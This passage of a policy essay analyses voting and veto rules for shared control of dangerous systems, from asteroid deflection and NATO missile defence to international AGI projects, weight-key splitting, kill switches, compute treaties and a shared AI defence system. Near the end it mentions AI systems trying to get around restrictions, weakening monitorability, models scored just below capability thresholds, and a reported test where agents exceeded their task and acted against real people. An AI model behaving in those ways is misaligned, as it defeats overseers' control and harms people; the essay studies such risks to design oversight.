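- The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to hand such devices, or control over them, to anyone else. This would rule out some forms of joint ownership.

A state might still escape blame by pleading necessity. It would have to show that the threat was clearly established, that nothing else would work, and that it was not seriously harming other states' essential interests. Other states could complain about the explosion afterwards unless they had consented to it, and silence would not count as consent.

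Lawyers disagree about how much protection this gives. Byers and colleagues see no serious legal barrier for a state in the asteroid's path, and doubt that a government facing destruction would care about one. *Against the Nuclear Option*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, calls the use of nuclear weapons for this purpose "legally dubious". The disagreement matters most for a state that is willing to help but is not itself in danger.

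The Security Council could settle the legal question, because its binding decisions override other treaties. Byers and colleagues point out that it can act fast. Within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it had ordered every state to stop the financing of terrorism. But any permanent member could veto a nuclear deflection. The General Assembly could then recommend one, but that would not make an illegal explosion legal.

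A veto in the Council would deny permission for a launch but would not physically prevent it. Any state with a suitable rocket can act alone, so the effective quota is one, and the space power most optimistic about a mission decides for everyone. Countries without such rockets depend on others, but the working group found no duty in international law to rescue other states. Most of the countries under 2024 YR4's possible path could not have launched a deflection mission themselves, so they would have needed at least one capable state to volunteer.

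### Moving the danger to someone else

A push that is too weak may only change where the asteroid lands. Byers and colleagues examine an imaginary asteroid from a 2023 exercise. Pushing it eastward was the shorter way to make it miss the Earth, but if the push fell short, the asteroid could land on countries in south-eastern Africa, including Mozambique, that had not been in danger before. Pushing it westward meant moving it more than twice as far, over the Atlantic and then over thinly populated parts of the United States and Mexico.

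Suppose an asteroid will kill a million people in one country. Pushing it off course has a four-in-five chance of making it miss the Earth, but if the push fails, the asteroid will hit a neighbouring country and kill two million. The push reduces the expected deaths from a million to 400,000, but moves all of them to a country that would otherwise have been safe. A majority of countries would probably approve the push, while the neighbour would probably block it if it had a veto. As with Weitzman's sunshade, more evidence would not end the disagreement.

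Compensation could make the neighbour's consent easier to get. A 1972 treaty makes a state that launches a space object fully liable for damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. The working group thought the treaty would ordinarily also apply to damage done by an asteroid that a spacecraft had moved, though this is less certain. If it does apply, a state that tried to help and failed could owe enormous sums, when it would have owed nothing had it not tried. The working group suggested discussing liability before any mission. Governments could agree, for example, to share the cost among all the countries the mission was meant to protect.

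Without such an agreement, a neighbour might use force to stop a mission that put its people at risk. Byers and colleagues ask whether it would bomb the launch site.

### Minutes of warning

A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres lands about thirteen minutes after launch. Satellites and radars use some of that time to detect and track it, and the interceptor needs several minutes to reach it, so the defenders have very little time to decide.

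NATO's council needs the agreement of all 32 members. If each government took ten minutes on average to find its leader and reach a decision, unanimity would take an average of 41 minutes, by the calculation used for the five owners. Even a simple majority would take more than seven minutes, which is too long for many interceptions.

The members therefore vote on the rules instead. In November 2010 they decided to build a defence for all of NATO's European territory, and in May 2012 they declared a first version ready. The council approves the rules of engagement in advance and can change them. Officers at NATO's air command in Ramstein, Germany, apply the rules and do not have to consult 32 governments when a missile appears. The main equipment is a radar in Turkey, interceptors in Romania and Poland, and ships based in Spain. The United States supplied the interceptors and can also use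 its ships under its own command.

Each member still has a veto, but can use it only while the rules are being drafted. Turkey, which borders Iran, objected to naming Iran as the threat, and the 2010 summit declaration named no country. The members could argue about this for weeks because no missile was on its way.

Delegating the decision is easier to accept because a mistaken interception usually does little harm. An interceptor fired at a false signal costs millions of dollars and may drop debris on the people below, but it does not start a war, as a mistaken nuclear strike could. Governments are more cautious when the target might hold passengers. If hijackers take over an airliner, the national government, not a NATO commander, normally decides whether to shoot it down.

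Rules written in advance can also contain mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both people aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, an error that the people who set the criteria had far more time to find than the crew did.

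### The talks with Russia

NATO also invited Russia to cooperate on missile defence in November 2010. President Dmitry Medvedev proposed dividing the work by sector. Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on the way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for Russia. Russian officials also argued for a single system under joint control, but NATO wanted separate systems that exchanged warnings, with each side deciding when to fire its own interceptors.

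NATO's main reason was that its members have promised to defend one another, and its secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said they could not hand this duty to an outsider. The Baltic states, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940, were especially unwilling to depend on Russia for protection.

Russia feared that the United States would later install faster interceptors that could stop Russian long-range missiles. An American first strike might then destroy most of Russia's missiles on the ground, and the shield might stop the rest. NATO replied that the interceptors were too few and in the wrong places to stop them. When NATO rejected joint control, Russia asked for a legally binding guarantee that the shield would not work against its forces. The United States offered only a political assurance, partly because the Senate was very unlikely to approve a treaty limiting missile defence.

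A shared trigger would have needed two keys, like the Thor missiles in Britain. If each side independently approved 90% of justified interceptions in time, a two-key system would fire at 81% of real attacks, while at least one of two separate systems covering the same area would fire at 99%. This is a strong argument for separate control of a defence whose mistakes have minor consequences.

The two sides were really arguing about Russia's power to block the interception of Russian missiles, not about false alarms. A Russian key would have reassured Moscow by giving it that power, and NATO could not accept the key for the same reason. Baruch had faced this problem in 1946, when the state he most wanted to restrain was the one asking for a veto.

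In March 2013 the United States cancelled the fast interceptors that had worried Russia most, but Moscow still wanted a binding guarantee. That October, President Putin disbanded his working group on missile defence cooperation with NATO. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO suspended all practical cooperation with Russia.

NATO had also proposed a joint centre for combining the two sides' radar data, which would not have required either side to share control over firing. It never opened, and neither did a similar centre in Moscow that the United States and Russia agreed on in 2000. Sharing warnings has been much easier for asteroids, partly because an asteroid's orbit reveals no military secrets. The International Asteroid Warning Network had 81 members by October 2025. Byers and colleagues recommend that rival powers keep exchanging such data even if they cannot cooperate on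 anything else.

### How much time a vote needs

If the owners have years of warning, they can vote on the actual case, wait for better evidence and vote again. A high voting quota can work, provided that they treat the last useful launch date as the deadline, not the day of impact. When there are only minutes of warning, the owners can vote only on the rules, before they know who will attack or where the debris will fall.

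Comets from beyond the outermost planet fall between these cases. Sagan and Ostro expected only a few months' warning. Owners who needed unanimity could use up most of that time deciding, before anyone began to build a spacecraft. To stop such a comet, they would need a rule agreed in advance and a powerful deflection system ready to launch. Sagan and Ostro considered the risks of keeping such a system even less acceptable than those of a defence against asteroids.

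## Shared AI projects and AI defence systems

States that shared powerful AI would sometimes have months to vote, because training a large model takes that long. But they would sometimes have only minutes, because a finished model can break into a computer network before ministers can be reached.

States could share ownership of a project to build very capable AI, with its staff, budget and contracts. They could also share a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers can use to run the model. Other possibilities are computing centres, or a finished system that defends all the owners against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Computing centres resemble the reactors of 1946 because they stand on one state's territory, and that state's soldiers can seize them. Weights are harder to protect because a thief can copy them and leave the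 original in place.

### Votes in an American-led project

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that the United States and eight allies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would be founders because they already share secrets with the United States. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would join because the chip industry depends on them. All members would ban training frontier AI outside the project.

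The plan ties votes to equity, as Intelsat did. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the project's rules, whether or not they join, and later buyers could take the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two thirds. These include the choice of company to build the AI, the principles the AI must follow, its deployment, the release of its weights and amendments to the treaty.

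With 52 of the 100 votes, Washington could decide every ordinary matter alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, or 66.7, so Washington could block any of them but would need 14.7 more votes to pass one. The eight allies together could supply those votes, with a third of a vote to spare, and so could the buyers of most of the 23%. If the allies, the later buyers and the countries with reserved shares each voted as a bloc, the reserved 10% would never change a result.

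Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends this imbalance. It argues that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries a say in a few decisions, and that the United States is more likely to join if it runs everything else.

The constraint on Washington depends on which shares count towards the total. Companies could buy equity but not vote, and the project would sell the 23% in stages, so nobody would own that 23% at first.

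| Shares that count | Total | Two thirds | Votes Washington lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| All but the reserved 10% | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| All but the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 51.3 | None |
| The founders' only | 67 | 44.7 | None |

If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then pass major decisions and amend the treaty alone. If the companies' shares stayed in the count, the United States would need 14.7 more votes from the remaining 25. The negotiators could avoid this problem by copying Intelsat's formula, which required a fixed margin above the largest member's own vote.

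The proposal's summary includes a second safeguard that is missing from the draft treaty the allies would sign. Major decisions would also need the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders (six), so any four allies could block a decision. Without this rule, a single government that had bought 15 of the 23 points could vote with the United States and outvote all eight allies.

Only countries with more than 1% of the investment can sit on the board, so some founders might be excluded. If the eight allies divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%.

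The allies would also have power beyond their shares in the project. Forethought lists threats they could make to get the US government to negotiate, such as withholding chips or the machines that make them. If the Dutch government were later outvoted, it could threaten to withhold those machines, because only a Dutch company makes the ones needed for the most advanced chips.

### Unlocking the weights and switching off the computers

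To stop the United States from taking the finished AGI for itself, the project would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder part of the key. Unlocking the weights would require two thirds of the founders to agree, so six allies could do it without the United States. They could then run the model themselves, because half of the computing power would be outside the United States.

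An American president seems unlikely to sign that. Raising the quota to seven or eight would not help, because the eight allies could still meet it without Washington, and a quota of nine would give New Zealand a veto. The founders could instead split the key into two halves. Washington would hold one, and any five of the eight allies could assemble the other. Unlocking would still take six founders, but neither side could do it alone.

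Even this lock would protect only stored copies, because a working centre has to hold the weights in usable form.

The computing centres would also have "kill switches which leadership from all founding members have access to". This could mean that each founder can switch the centres off alone, or that all nine must act together. Forethought says the purpose is to guard against an American takeover. The second reading would defeat that purpose, because the United States would have to agree to the shutdown.

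The first reading makes needless shutdowns likely. If each of the nine founders has a 3% chance a year of using its switch without good reason, perhaps during a quarrel over trade, the chance of at least one such shutdown is 24% a year. Requiring four founders to act together would reduce that to about one in 11,000. A quota of four would also still allow the founders to stop most real takeovers. If each of the eight allies independently had an 80% chance of recognising a takeover and acting, at least four would do so 99% of the time. These numbers are too favourable, since allies share intelligence and might all make the same mistake, but a quota of about four still looks much better than one or nine.

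A host that seized a centre could cut the cables before the allies sent a shutdown signal. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests instead that several countries regularly send signed messages to the centres, which would run only as long as enough messages arrived. Cutting the cables would then stop the computers. In one version, two thirds of the countries could halt the centres by ceasing to send messages. With nine countries, the centres would need at least four messages to keep running.

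That quota is less sensitive than the four-founder switch. On the same assumptions, six allies would stop sending messages in only 80% of takeovers. The design would also let outside hackers shut the project down by blocking the messages, and a host with enough time could replace the hardware that checks them.

### Shares in a company

Bostrom would rather leave AGI to companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy than to a project run jointly by governments. A joint project would need vast public funds, could take years to set up, and would have to keep its secrets while employing people from many countries. It would not stop rival projects unless governments separately agreed to ban them.

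A company can start at once under laws that investors already trust. Bostrom also argues that a company would be more inclusive than a US national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. Either the company or the host government could stop a dangerous model, the company by declining to release it and the government by forbidding it.

However, both would normally be in the same country, and a large shareholder may have few votes. Bostrom imagines classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and perhaps a limit of 20% of the shares for any one country. Suppose 1% of all shares carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one. The holders of that 1% have 91% of the votes, and someone whose 1,000-vote shares make up 0.55% of all shares can control the company. A country that owned 20% of all shares, each with one vote, would have 1.8% of the votes.

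Foreign shareholders would also have little protection if the American government seized the company. Bostrom answers that rich and influential Americans would own shares too and would resist. Their resistance may prevent a punitive tax, but it is less likely to prevent a seizure if a president believes the country's survival is at stake.

Formal votes of any kind may matter less in a very fast AI transition. Bostrom compares such a transition to a military campaign, which commanders cannot run by issuing regulations, and expects the outcome to depend increasingly on the values and competence of the people in key posts.

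### A halt that two governments control

Others object to the project itself, whoever owns it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI far more capable than humans would act as people intend, and that an international body would know no more than a company. It calls on governments to halt development, possibly for decades. A joint project might follow once researchers had a years-long record of solving such problems.

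This objection exposes a gap in MacAskill's voting rule. The rule lists deploying a model as a major decision, but not starting a larger training run, although a general safety policy would need two thirds of the votes. If the danger begins once the model exists, the allies' vote on deployment may come too late.

Forethought accepts that the project would speed up AI, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. In return, a project with no close rivals would have enough of a lead to pause for months at a critical point. The value of this trade-off depends on whether the project would really pause. Unless the safety policy required a pause, it would be an ordinary decision, so Washington would decide.

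Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for their proposed halt. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), slightly less than several leading models of 2025 had used, and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body would handle daily work, but either government could veto its decisions.

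An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve any monitored run in writing before it could start. Under this two-key rule, a refusal does little harm, since the worst result is usually a delayed experiment. Stopping a run is supposed to be easier, because the technical body can order a pause by itself. But the veto that China and the United States hold over that body's decisions seems to cover pauses too. If so, either country could cancel a pause of its own runs. Exempting pauses from the veto could fix this.

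The treaty also lets the head of the technical body change the training limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it, so either government can let a tighter limit expire by withholding approval.

A fixed limit on computing becomes looser as AI training grows more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, after two years of deadlock a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took nine times as much computing when the treaty began. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend, but they might fail. The governments could reverse the default by having the limit fall by two-thirds each year unless both agreed to keep it. A deadlock would then make the limit stricter, which suits a treaty whose purpose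 is caution, but this default would also give the more cautious government great power over the other's industry.

### Chips that obey several governments

AI chips could enforce some rules themselves, whereas a treaty limit needs inspectors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip in a tamper-proof casing with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set the chip's rules.

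*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how states might share that power. In the basic version, a few major states or blocs must all sign any new set of rules, which expires after, say, three months. If the rules aren't renewed or replaced by then, the chips lock.

If every decision required unanimity, one state could threaten to shut down the world's AI by refusing to sign. The threat would be especially dangerous from a state that had secretly broken the lock on its own chips, because its refusal would disable only other states' chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a majority could extend the old rules. With three states, new rules would need all three signatures, while extending the old ones would need only two. No state could then force a shutdown alone, but two could still force one together to put pressure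 on the third.

Letting a single state extend the rules would remove that danger, but a state could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own computing centres.

Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing unanimity with a supermajority. A coalition could then write rules that slowed down only the type of chip a particular rival used. Unanimity prevents this, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are. A possible compromise is to let chips fall back on a restrictive set of permanent rules instead of locking. Small computations would always be possible, so losing a vote would do less harm. They expect this fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

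In their model of two rivals, keeping such an agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A government then gains by breaking the agreement first only if it has more than about a 74% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1. If winning is worth 3, the threshold falls to about 37%, so a government would break the agreement even for a 50% chance of winning. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends heavily on how much governments want to dominate each other, which nobody can measure.

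### What a trigger could measure

An automatic trigger for AI requires a measurable threshold. The Forethought series includes a plan in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other nations together to draft treaties once AI reached certain levels of ability. An occasional false alarm would be tolerable because the pause would last only a month. Determining when AI has reached those levels is harder.

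The amount of computing is easy to define, and inspectors can check it, but it is only a proxy for danger, and a single invention can change how much computing a dangerous model needs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A trigger based on tests of ability therefore reacts only after the model exists. The developer may also have a reason to make the model score just below the threshold.

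A trigger could instead react to bad behaviour, such as an AI system trying to get around its restrictions, but only if someone notices. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Their tests for Britain's AI Security Institute indicate that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

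If a monitor catches 90% of forbidden actions, each independently of the others, three in a row will escape it one time in a thousand. If it catches only half, three in a row will escape one time in eight, and the absence of an alarm is then weak evidence that the system is safe. An alarm can still be a good reason to stop a model automatically, but the absence of one should never automatically permit the next step.

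Expert judgment avoids some of these problems but again raises the question of who chooses the experts. Members of MacAskill's draft treaty would have to replace it within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Appointing the committee is not on the list of major decisions, so Washington could presumably choose its members and influence when the five years began. Five years may also be too long, because Forethought considers it possible that AI software could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, and the important decisions might then all come before the treaty is renegotiated.

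### A shared defence, decision by decision

Governments already have reason to want a common defence against AI-assisted attacks. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the country's work and pensions ministry in November (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

UK Prime Minister Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on rules for AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the main principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The proposed Manchester Compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). None of this would create joint ownership, and the principle leaves open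 which humans should be in control when governments disagree. But shared incident reports are a natural first step towards a shared defence.

Suppose ten governments own a system that watches their computer networks for attacks. It also checks orders to companies that make DNA, in case someone is assembling a dangerous virus. The owners could give each decision its own rule.

| Decision | Possible rule | If the owners do nothing |
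|---|---|---|
| Alert | Any owner, or the system itself | The warning goes out |
| Block an attack | Automatic, within limits each owner has accepted | The block soon ends |
| Strike back | Seven of ten, after four separate investigations agree | No strike |
| Stop | One owner at home, three of ten everywhere | The system keeps running |
| Update | Staff for repairs, seven of ten for a new model | The old version stays |
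| Change the rules | Eight of ten, after three months' notice | The old rules stay |

Any one owner of a shared AI defence system should be able to send a warning. If ten owners each have an independent 30% chance of spotting an attack, at least one will spot it 97% of the time, but three or more will do so only 62% of the time. Requiring three owners to agree would therefore lose about a third of the warnings. A false warning takes up a few hours of some analysts' time. Warnings about disease can do more harm, because other countries may close their borders, so the system should first alert the owners in private. Because one owner is enough, a government that wants to hide an outbreak could not stop its neighbours from reporting it.

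Suppose a hostile program starts on one computer and doubles its reach every ten minutes. It will have infected 64 machines after an hour and about 260,000 after three. Ten governments could not vote in time, and even one official on night duty might be too slow. The owners of a shared defence system can instead agree in advance on what it may do to block an attack, as NATO's members do for missile defence. Each owner would set limits for its own networks, and a block would end after an hour unless a national official extended it.

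Those limits matter because attackers will try to set off the system. They could fake an infection at a bank or a hospital so that the system disconnects it. The system could therefore require human approval before disconnecting life-support equipment or more than a small share of a country's computers, but this would slow its response to the largest attacks.

Blocking DNA orders is easier. If the system screens a million orders a year, wrongly flags one in a thousand, and only one order is dangerous, then about one flagged order in a thousand will be dangerous. That is enough to justify holding each flagged order for two days while someone checks it, but not arresting the customers.

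**Strike back.** Disabling an attacker's computers abroad is much riskier, because attackers often work through other people's machines. Suppose the first suspicion is wrong two times in three, and striking an innocent country does a hundred times the harm of letting an attacker go. The ratio R from the five-owner example is then 200. If each owner judges independently and is right 80% of the time, seven votes out of ten give an evidence ratio of 256, which is just enough to justify striking.

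But if all ten owners only read the shared system's report, their ten votes amount to one judgment with a ratio of 4, which no quota would make sufficient. The owners would need four separate investigations that all agreed, which would again give a combined ratio of 256. They would usually have time for these, because the block limits the damage while they investigate.

A 2026 incident is another reason to keep this decision away from machines. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AI agents that went beyond their task during a cyber test and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened the agents' internet access and begun monitoring the tests live. If trained testers can lose control of agents in this way, ten governments should be slow to give such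 agents permission to attack.

The safest choice may be for the joint system to include no weapons. Owners who voted for a strike would then have to use their own forces, and each government would have to decide again whether to take part. This protection is incomplete, because a system that finds weaknesses in its owners' software also shows where others are vulnerable.

Each owner should be able to switch the system off within its own borders, since that owner would bear most of the consequences. Switching it off everywhere is more dangerous and should require three of the ten owners. With the 5% risk of hostility assumed earlier, the chance that at least three owners turn hostile is only 1.2%, against 40% for at least one. Three owners would still be enough to stop a system that had plainly gone wrong. To keep a small group from using a long shutdown to coerce the others, the halt could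 end after a week unless six owners voted to extend it.

Attackers change their methods constantly, so the staff must be able to update the defence system's software without a vote. But a faulty update could do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Except during an attack, the staff could test each update on 1% of the machines for a day before installing it on the rest.

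Adopting a new AI model is a bigger step, because it may behave in ways nobody has seen before. The owners could require seven votes and their own tests before switching to it. If they cannot agree, the old model should keep running. Aarne and Petrie's chips lock when their rules expire, but a defence system that locked during a disagreement would leave ten countries exposed.

**Changing the rules.** Amending the rules must take at least as many votes as striking back, which takes seven. Otherwise, a smaller group could first lower the number of votes needed to strike back. Requiring eight of ten votes meets this condition and lets three owners block a change. Unanimity would protect each owner better, but a single owner could then block any change while attackers found ways around the rules.

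With three months' notice, an outvoted owner could leave before the new rules applied to it. The departing owner would know in detail how the others defend themselves, so they would have to change their keys and look again for weaknesses it might know about.
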